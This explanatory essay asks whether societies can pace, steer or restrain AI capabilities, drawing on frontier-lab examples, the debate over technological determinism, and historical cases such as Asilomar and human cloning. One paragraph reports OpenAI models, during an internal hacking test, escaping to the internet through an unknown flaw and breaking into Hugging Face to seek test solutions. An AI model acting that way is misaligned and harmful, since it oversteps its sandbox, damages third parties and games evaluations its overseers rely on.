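# Can society still choose which AI capabilities are developed?

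## What would it mean for a society to choose which AI capabilities are built?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. One model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Each of these is a capability, meaning something an AI system can do at a stated level. The level matters because the term "cyber capabilities" covers both spotting a common bug in a short program, which hardly anyone objects to, and breaking into a company's network.

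A handful of companies build these models, and competition and profit strongly influence what they build next. The default path is what those companies would build, and in what order, if no one intervened. A society can choose its AI capabilities to the extent that people can deliberately move development off that path.

The question became pressing in 2026, when people inside AI companies began to raise it in public. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to back tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop new AI systems. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

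### How a frontier model gets its capabilities

An AI model gets its abilities from training, rather than from programmers writing them in line by line. The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the outputs better. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages, and somebody makes a choice at every stage.

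Developers begin by collecting and cleaning text, images and code, much of it from the internet. At this stage they decide what to leave out: duplicates, private information and, if they wish, documents that contain dangerous knowledge.

In pre-training, a model works through billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model usually means predicting the next piece of a text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no particular job. The developer has only coarse control at this stage. It sets the mix of data, the size of the model and the length of the run, but it cannot simply choose one skill and exclude a closely related one. A model that learns to predict program code, for example, will also tend to learn something about how code goes wrong, because that helps it predict the code.

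Post-training is more selective. Developers may show the base model worked examples from a field such as radiology. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the results automatically, so the model can practise at enormous scale. Developers choose the tasks, so they could train a model to write better programs or to break into computers. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. If so, a growing part of progress now depends on tasks that developers choose, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to influence which capabilities are built.

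Then the developer turns the model into a product. It adds tools such as a web browser, adds filters that block some requests, and decides who can use the product. It may sell access over the internet or publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify the model ("open weights"). Once thousands of people have copied the weights, no one can recall them.

Developing and running AI systems requires compute, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity that support them. The compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). A company has to divide its chips between serving paying customers, running safety research and building the next model. This division is a decision about what gets built, and outsiders rarely see it. Funders decide a good deal before development starts, because building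 a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and someone has to be willing to pay.

### Pacing, steering, restraint and access

Public argument about "slowing AI down" or "controlling AI" tends to conflate four things. AI that finds software flaws is a useful example for distinguishing them, partly because such systems exist and partly because they are dual use, meaning they serve both harmful and protective purposes. A defender can fix a flaw once it is found, but an attacker can write an exploit, a program that uses the same flaw to break in.

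Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a flaw-finder of this kind, though nobody had set out to train one. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) reports that the company did not train the model on security tasks. The skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, the related capabilities that Anthropic had chosen to develop.

*Pacing* means changing how fast frontier capabilities advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for slowing the improvement of models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. When his company moves pre-training from November to January, it delays everything the next model would do, including both finding flaws better and repairing them. The mix of capabilities stays the same. A six-week postponement may also slow progress by less than six weeks, because, as Amodei acknowledged,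 smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and will recover some of the time (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

*Steering* means changing which capabilities developers build, or the order in which they arrive. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that governance can shape the direction of development as well as slow it. Companies can also steer their own development. When training Claude Opus 4.7, the first model it released after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities, as quoted by ITPro. It then left cyber-focused training out of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026.

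Quartz (2026) reported that in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities almost as often as Mythos 5, the company's strongest cyber model at that point (79.4% of the time against 80%). It was much worse at turning them into working exploits, succeeding in 4 challenges where Mythos 5 succeeded in 13. Anthropic attributed whatever cyber skill Opus 5 had to general gains in capability. The lack of cyber training may explain the weaker exploits, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that the model's smaller size mattered too. He expects withholding such training to work only for a while. It is unclear from these results how much each factor mattered, since the models differ in both training and size.

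One form of steering is differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. For software flaws, this would mean getting good at repairing them before anyone gets good at exploiting them.

*Restraint* means deciding not to build a capability, for a time or for good. Withholding cyber training from Opus 5 was not restraint, because Anthropic already had Mythos 5, which was better at cyberattacks. Restraint would have meant not building Mythos 5 and, if the aim was to keep the capability out of the world, no equivalent from OpenAI or anyone else. Proposals for restraint usually concern superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability in all areas. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans such a system could become.

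*Access* concerns who may use capabilities that already exist. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could patch their own software before the model, or one like it, became widely available. Its later Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the public version, sends risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Developers can restrict access quite precisely. According to Mowshowitz, the filters on Opus 5 let users analyse source code but block them from searching for flaws in binaries, the compiled form in which most commercial programs ship. This restriction is sensible because a program's owner has the source code, while an intruder often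 has only the binary.

A society can restrict access to an AI model without choosing which capabilities are developed. Fortune (2026) reported that US export controls led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026, and that officials' findings about GPT-5.6 forced OpenAI to delay its full release and split it into restricted tiers. Even these strong measures left the models' capabilities unchanged. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same distinction. It counts limiting a company's compute, or its use of AI to automate research, as pacing, but not making the company hold finished models back for longer, because capabilities keep growing at the same speed.

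Restricting customers' access also doesn't limit how a company uses its models internally. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released to customers. For this internal test, both models' tendency to refuse requests had been reduced. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for solutions to the test.

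The four categories overlap at the edges. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes an experimental 14-day waiting period at Anthropic, during which staff may not use a newly trained model for research into the capabilities of the next one. The rule limits access for Anthropic's own staff, but its purpose is pacing. The important question about any measure is which of the four it would change.

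### Delaying a capability and forgoing it

A delay succeeds if something useful happens before it ends, even if the capability spreads afterwards. Glasswing rested on this reasoning. Anthropic expected other models with similar skill to appear, and the plan required only enough time for the owners of important software to fix the flaws Mythos Preview found. If they use the time for something else, the delay will have achieved very little.

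Forgoing a capability for good is much harder, because the decision has to bind every developer able to build it, including those who become able later as chips get cheaper and methods improve. How hard it is depends largely on whether anyone has built the capability yet. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a teacher that already has the capability. Once one developer has built it, others can catch up cheaply, and keeping it from them becomes a matter of slowing its spread.

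Some proposals fall between delay and permanent restraint. In a 2025 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence that governments would not lift until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety reported that the letter drew over 50,000 signatures. The prohibition would be temporary if those conditions were met and permanent if they never were, and its supporters need not agree on which outcome they expect.

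Whatever the particular danger, delay also lets evidence accumulate while the decision is still open, provided that someone is collecting it. This helps with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### What "can choose" may mean

Suppose someone proposes that companies should build AI that repairs software flaws well before AI that exploits them. Can society choose that?

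A society can technically make this choice if some training method produces a model that can repair software flaws but not exploit them. The Opus 5 figures are partial and unclear evidence that the two abilities can be separated to some degree. Separating them may still have unacceptable drawbacks. Customers may not want a programming model that understands flaws less well, defenders may need working exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and a country that holds back may lose ground to one that does not. Even if the choice is technically possible and the drawbacks are small, it may be politically unlikely because the people with the power to require it do not intend to.

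Much of the disagreement about AI policy comes from confusing these senses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. These reasons concern what a pause would sacrifice, who would carry on regardless, and whether a pause is needed, but none shows that one is technically impossible. Eli Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China seems determined to race. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far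 longer than the American lead over China, so he considers not pausing much more dangerous than Amodei does. The word "infeasible" mostly obscures their disagreement over how hard the safety problem is and what rivals would do.

In their July statement, AI company employees said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked for the ability to slow down but left open whether anyone should use it. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. The signatories believed that even governments that wanted coordinated pacing could not yet achieve it in 2026, but evidently thought that people could build the tools.

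### Who does the choosing

Several groups within a society share the choice of which AI capabilities are built. Firms decide what to train. Legislatures can attach duties to training itself, as the European Union has done for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Agencies apply such rules and sometimes stretch older ones, such as export controls, to cover new cases, and courts decide whether the agencies have the authority to do so. Voters choose legislators, though not necessarily with AI in mind. Researchers can publish, warn, organise or resign.

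These powers apply at different stages. In the case of the flaw-finding models, Anthropic decided which tasks to set for Mythos Preview in training and what to leave out when training Opus 5. The American government intervened later, over access. A company that steers its own models does change what gets built, but society has made the choice only if people outside the company could have brought about a different decision.

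To choose which AI capabilities are built, a society would have to know that there was a decision to make. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and test most advanced models, and least about models that companies use only internally. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but it also means that a legislature or agency may first hear of a capability some time after a company has built it and started using it.

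## Is the order in which technologies appear fixed in advance?

Steering AI makes sense only if capabilities could arrive in a different order from the one competition would produce. Technological determinism holds that human choice does not substantially alter the course of technology, which implies that people could not change this order enough to matter.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim, about as strongly as anyone has, that people will end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by much the same route, whatever they choose now. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They have something to gain if talented people believe them, which is a reason to check their argument closely but doesn't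 make it wrong.

### The determinist argument

The argument that the order is fixed begins with the fact that some technologies depend on others. Nobody could invent the telescope before people had learned to grind lenses, or electric lighting before they could generate electricity. Players of strategy games call a diagram of such dependencies a "tech tree", after the one in the video game *Civilization*. According to Asterisk's *the universal tech tree*, the game's designer, Sid Meier, put his tree together after cursory research and meant to make the "real" one later. Barnett and colleagues believe that a real tree exists and that people discover it rather than design it.

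People who think the order is fixed mainly cite how often several people make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could smelt aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and running an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design. The sociologist Robert K. Merton concluded that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

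Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the New World in 1519, the Aztecs' civilisation had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farming, cities laid out on rectangular grids, the number zero, currency, tax-collecting bureaucracies and standing armies. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that societies tend to find it eventually.

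Societies have turned down some technologies, but the essay argues that they do so only when little is at stake. The United States could neglect nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and several countries built them. On this account, efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. AI would be an extreme case because it could in principle perform any task.

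The same argument applies to the choice between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, which many people hope is still open. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without any workers. On this view, companies that replace labour will outcompete those that assist it, so someone will build the replacements. People would then be able to choose only whether to speed up the process or leave it to others.

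### Many orders fit the same tree

Dependencies between technologies rule out some sequences but leave many possible. The telescope needs lenses and the electric light needs a generator, but the telescope and the electric light don't need each other, so either could come first. Suppose two lines of research have three inventions each, and each invention requires the one before it in its line. The six inventions can still appear in twenty orders. Real technology has far more than two lines, so even a complete and correct tech tree would leave most of the sequence undecided.

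In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago applies this to computer security. He sees no reason in principle why tools for attack must come before tools for defence: "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." Drago has a commercial interest in the question, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep individual people competitive with automation.

If the order is fixed, something besides technical prerequisites must determine which of the technologies within reach comes next. Barnett and colleagues say that economic incentives do. That may be so, but governments change incentives all the time through taxes, subsidies, liability rules and purchases, which they can't do with a technical prerequisite such as the need for lenses.

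A more careful form of determinism makes no claim about order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. The conjecture is almost impossible to refute because it has no deadline. But someone who wants to steer AI doesn't need to refute it, because one can consistently believe that everything useful will be built eventually and that it matters a great deal what is built first. Bostrom himself introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper, as Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*.

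The technology writer Kevin Kelly defends the idea of a fixed order. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, he writes that this would require the same inventions, described abstractly enough, to arise in roughly the same relative order if history ran again. On his site The Technium, he also distinguishes two senses of "inevitable." Nearly everything is inevitable in the sense that some tinkerer will eventually build it, even a jetpack or a glow-in-the-dark cat, but few such things will be widely adopted.

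A jetpack prototype hardly matters, but once one developer has built an AI capability, others can copy it cheaply. Kelly's weaker sense of "inevitable", that a technology will be built at least once, is therefore enough to cause concern about dangerous capabilities. The date of the first working version also matters more than it does for most inventions.

### What simultaneous invention shows

Kelly (2010) quotes a catalogue of parallel inventions from 1420 to 1901, which lists five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. He suggests that if such inventions are typical, a rerun of history should produce them in a very similar order.

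Hall and Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, so either man was replaceable. This doesn't show that the order in which technologies appear is fixed, because both men lived in industrial societies that had electric generators, wanted cheap metal and granted patents. Their case is weak evidence about what would have happened under different incentives, and a government that wants to redirect technology works largely by changing incentives.

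A catalogue of inventions also leaves out whatever nobody invented. The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile* quotes the historian Thomas Misa, who warns that we see only the results of past decisions and wrongly assume there was no other path to the present. Evidence of inventions made twice is far easier to collect than evidence of inventions that were feasible for a century but never made, so any count of the two will favour determinism.

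Another question is how simultaneous the inventions really are. Barnett and colleagues give GPT-4 as one example of invention following quickly once the prerequisites are in place. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model of that level first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, which is a short gap by historical standards.

Two years is a long time in AI. *From AGI to ASI* estimates the growth of "effective compute", which combines spending on chips, the quality of the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. Spending has grown about 2.5-fold a year, computation per dollar 1.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these make roughly elevenfold growth a year, which the paper rounds down to tenfold. At that rate, effective compute grows a hundredfold in two years. Two years would also have been a long head start for the companies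 that were patching the flaws in their software that Mythos Preview could find.

### Roads without carts

The comparison between the Spanish and the Aztecs is weaker than it first appears. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that civilisations made independently, but Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys, not on vehicles. The Maya, also in Mesoamerica, had no carts but built raised and paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long, so good roads came before wheeled transport there.

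Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He doesn't show that handcarts would have been worth using in that terrain. A determinist can also fairly say that if the different order had a physical cause, it isn't evidence of choice. It is still evidence against a single order that all societies follow.

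Drago's other examples concern timing. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. People in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own and coordinated in other ways.

A determinist might answer that such societies were not technological civilisations in the relevant sense. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas (2026) considers five ways to draw that line and finds problems with each. If a civilisation is defined as a society with monumental stone buildings, then the finding that all civilisations built in stone is circular. A test based on lasting art favours societies that used durable materials. The Kushan put up wooden towers of 400 to 700 feet in what is now Peshawar in the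 second century, but lightning eventually burned them down. Judging societies by how well they treated their people would exclude inventive but brutal empires, and judging them by how well they withstood shocks would exclude the many advanced states that fell to less advanced neighbours.

The remaining criterion is whether a society helped bring about the industrial revolution. Maas takes this one most seriously. But historians disagree about whether the main cause was coal, population, printing, a culture of improvement or something else, so they can't agree on which earlier technologies mattered. Maas recommends considering evidence from all kinds of societies and weighing each case on its merits.

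He also quotes the best argument against doing so, which comes from the economic historian Robert Heilbroner. Heilbroner thought that market economies act on invention like a force field, making the path of technology far more predictable in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. If Heilbroner was right, we can learn little about modern technology from either the unused wheel or the similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish. Barnett and colleagues would then lose half of their evidence, leaving the claim about competition, which bears most directly on AI.

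### Selection by competition

Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) reviewed 60 works from three leading journals in the history and social study of technology, and found that scholars mostly used the term "technological determinism" to dismiss one another's claims. Dafoe thought the idea deserved more serious treatment, and made it more rigorous by proposing a mechanism, "military–economic adaptationism".

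Suppose ten states could adopt a technology that would make them richer and stronger, but nine decline because they dislike what it would do to their societies. The tenth adopts it and grows. Over time the other nine either adopt it too or lose influence, and some may disappear. Eventually the technology is everywhere, although most of the states never wanted it. *From AGI to ASI*, which Dafoe co-wrote, warns that the same process could override attempts to slow AI down, because sustained rivalry favours technologies that help groups compete, regardless of their effect on human welfare.

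Dafoe limits the claim to long periods and many competitors, where selection shows up. Politics and preferences can still matter a lot when a particular company or agency chooses a particular design. Such a theory may predict that every surviving great power will have a given capability by the end of a century without predicting the decade in which it appears.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, provide some of the best data on whether states behave this way. They tracked the use of twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They theorize that governments often give in to established industries that want to keep a new technology out, but resist those industries when foreign rivals look threatening. They expect such threats to be more common when power is spread among many states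 than when a few dominate.

The index of how concentrated power was in each year combines each state's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. It would be zero if all states were equally powerful and one if a single state held everything. When the index was one standard deviation below its average, the use of new technologies per person grew by about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. At those rates, use doubles in about twelve and a half years rather than about sixteen.

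Milner and Solstad's results suggest that rivalry pushes governments towards new technology, but they give much less support to the idea that technology follows a fixed course. The study examined how fast countries adopted existing technologies, mostly ones invented abroad, and explicitly set invention aside. Its statistical model, which also includes regime type, war and the technology's spread in other countries, accounts for only about 9% of the variation in yearly adoption within countries. If the speed of adoption changes with the distribution of power and the influence of lobbies, then politics affects it.

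Competitive selection among states also leaves room for choice about the order in which technologies are developed. It disadvantages states that fall behind in wealth or power, so the pressure is strongest on a state that gives up something its rivals have. A state that learned to repair software flaws two years before it learned to exploit them would not obviously be weaker, and might well be safer. If two orders would leave a state about equally strong, competition gives no reason to expect one over the other.

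The mechanism also assumes that rivals cannot hold one another to limits, but their ability to do so has varied. Milner and Solstad note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology during the Cold War, when power was highly concentrated.

### How much depends on where one starts

Economists call a process path-dependent if early events have lasting effects on where it ends up. *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy's review of the research on innovation, concludes that path dependence in technology is probably strong but limited. New technologies often combine existing ones, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. A hundred components yield 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Inventors explore only a small and somewhat haphazard selection of these combinations. Some of what they find then gets an early lead, often by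 luck, and keeps it because the leading technology attracts more money and skill.

Clancy also sees limits to how much technological history could vary. Perhaps only a few of the possible combinations are useful, people can reach the same laws of nature by many routes, and inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. He therefore expects the major technological paradigms to appear eventually in almost any history, but thinks policy can have a big effect on their "timing, sequence, and details". That influence falls well short of full control, but it includes the order in which technologies appear, which is what steering aims to change.

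Accidents can also affect the order in which technologies appear. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and a nuclear war had followed, the technologies of the next fifty years would very likely have appeared in a different order. But the influence of such accidents is not evidence that people can steer technology in a direction they intend.

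Barnett and colleagues allow that societies may be able to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use, and deny only that they can forgo it altogether. This means they concede more than their headline claim suggests, because anyone who can delay some technologies and not others can change the order in which they appear. For example, if an attacking tool would arrive in one year and a defensive tool in two, delaying the attacking tool by eighteen months would put the defensive tool first, even though both would still be built, as the determinists predict.

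They similarly discount human cloning as a counterexample, because it became feasible only about a generation ago. That is reasonable if the question is whether people will ever clone humans. In AI, a delay of a generation would be far longer than most advocates of pacing ask for.

More broadly, Drago complains that no evidence could count against the theory. If a society goes without some technology, the determinist can say that the advantage was not decisive or that not enough time has passed. If the society builds it, the determinist can say that this confirms the theory. To make the theory testable, its defenders would have to say beforehand which technologies offer a decisive advantage and how long societies could resist them. The essay identifies AI that replaces workers as one such technology, but gives no date by which resistance would end.

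Drago also thinks that the order in which AI capabilities arrive can affect the long-term outcome, though his argument is speculative. Companies have more reason to build AI that assists people when ordinary people earn money and can pay for it. If AI that replaces workers comes first, many of those customers may lose their incomes, and the market for assistive AI could shrink before the products are any good.

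*Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Barnett and colleagues, is by a self-described technodeterminist. The essay compares AI with the end of the British Empire. Independence was inevitable, but Canada and Australia reached it slowly and peacefully, whereas India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The author expects that people will die if delaying AI holds up self-driving cars or medical advances, but argues that speeding AI up is also a choice that does harm, and that anyone who does so ought to defend it as a choice.

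Belief in inevitability may itself affect what happens. AI companies depend on a small number of exceptional researchers, and Drago suspects that Mechanize tells them the outcome is settled in order to recruit them. He compares this to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start one. This is a weak refutation of inevitability, since people can expect an event and still want to bring it forward, as Barnett and colleagues openly say they do. But if enough researchers help build a technology because they think resisting it is pointless, it will arrive sooner than it otherwise would have.

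### Where the determinists are right

Simultaneous discovery means that a person or company is unlikely to keep a capability out of the world just by declining to build it. Several companies have similar chips, methods and customers, so if one doesn't build something, another probably will before long. A company acting alone can still gain time or use its resources on something more protective, but to change the order by much, it also has to change what the others do.

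The determinists are also right that a technology gets harder to resist as the advantage it offers grows. A government can easily turn down a technology that has good substitutes, but it will find it harder to turn down one that promises faster growth, better weapons and faster research all at once. The pressure to have such a technology will last as long as the rivalry does. Delaying it for two years may be feasible even if giving it up forever is not, so a plan that depends on everyone giving it up forever is a poor one.

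Finally, dependencies may restrict the choice more in AI than Drago's arrows and shields suggest. Repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first, and Mythos Preview learned to find flaws without any security training. When two capabilities come from the same training, a developer can't simply decide to develop them years apart, and can choose only the order of any further work each still needs.

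## Have societies held back or redirected technologies before?

Barnett and colleagues believe that societies turn down a technology only when little is at stake. Testing this requires cases in which somebody gave up something valuable, and at least two research projects have looked for such cases.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many people at the time thought them inevitable. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The Soviet Union cancelled an early form of internet. Maas's full list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more investigation.

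Few of these cases involve a society weighing a danger and deciding to hold back. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Such delays don't show that people can choose when a technology arrives. Maas finds that concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure was the real motive in only a few cases.

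The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. It has studied nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion.

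But it is often unclear who would have profited from these technologies, and a company that passes up a benefit it could never have collected hasn't resisted much temptation. Rick Korzekwa, in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. For example, an earlier covid vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have sold many more doses.

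We can't estimate how often restraint succeeds from either project. Maas set out to collect cases of restraint, and AI Impacts' researchers found theirs by brainstorming, asking around, searching the literature and picking promising examples. Nobody has counted how often people were tempted and gave in. With 160 cases of restraint, the success rate would be 80% if there were 200 temptations in all, but 0.8% if there were 20,000.

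The opposite error is to undercount successful restraint. Maas points out that people remember the failures of arms control but tend to overlook weapons that were never built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Nobody knows how large either error is, so we can't correct for them. Individual cases are more useful for learning how restraint worked and why it failed.

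### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that a cancer-causing gene might spread through the population, and contacted Berg to insist that the experiment stop. Mertz gave it up, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025).

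Other researchers went ahead with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria types of resistance they did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

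In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA experiments should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in July 1976, with stricter precautions for more hazardous experiments. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit. Some others required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

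American legislators proposed laws, but none passed. The NIH didn't need one, because it funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw the money. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that private companies also complied, even though the NIH did not fund them.

The recombinant DNA pause placed only a small burden on scientists. It lasted about seven months, and they expected to go back to work afterwards. Nobody lost sales because the technique had no practical application yet. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) acknowledged this lack of applications.

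Commercial interest soon followed. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the resulting clones after discovering the breach, before eventually destroying them.

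The feared diseases never appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counted hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. In hindsight the moratorium was unnecessary, but the scientists could not have known that in 1974, and they lost little by waiting to find out. Berg doubted that the same approach would work in later controversies. The Asilomar participants all wanted the science to continue, preferred to write the rules themselves, and finished before a determined opposition had formed. He thought a similar conference on an issue with economic interests and entrenched moral disagreement would end in acrimony.

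### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Cloning a person has stayed off limits for much longer. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell, and dozens of countries later banned cloning to produce a child. UN members tried to negotiate a treaty but could not agree whether it should also ban cloning embryos for research, so in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration. No one has given credible evidence of a cloned baby.

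Societies have held back from cloning humans for nearly thirty years, but they had little incentive to do it. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept such odds. People who want children usually have other ways to have them, and a country gains no wealth or military power from clones.

Gene editing of embryos could remove an inherited disease from a family for good. *Trust in Science* points out that the debate about it followed the same course as the one about recombinant DNA, with informal discussions, then a published call for a ban on some uses, then a larger conference. Even so, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had made the first gene-edited babies, and he went to prison for three years.

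The restraint on editing human embryos is now under commercial pressure. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that tests gene editors on cells from donated embryos. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, and Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from even considering such experiments. The company's chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to produce enough data to change that. At least one other American company, Preventive, is doing similar work.

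Parents can already test embryos and implant one without a harmful mutation. Doctors can also treat some diseases after birth by editing cells that patients don't pass on to their children. These substitutes reduce the pressure to edit embryos but don't work for everyone. One couple who donated embryos to Origin, and invested in it, have gone through rounds of IVF trying to avoid passing on a mutation that causes cancer. They got one healthy embryo but lost the pregnancy.

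Technical progress has also made restraint harder. In 2018, people could object that embryo editing was far too inaccurate, but newer methods are more precise. Preventive's co-founder Lucas Harrington once estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. A company that finds American law too strict could offer its services in a country with looser rules.

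### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a much harder test of restraint, because they give a state an enormous advantage within a few years. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but today nine countries have them.

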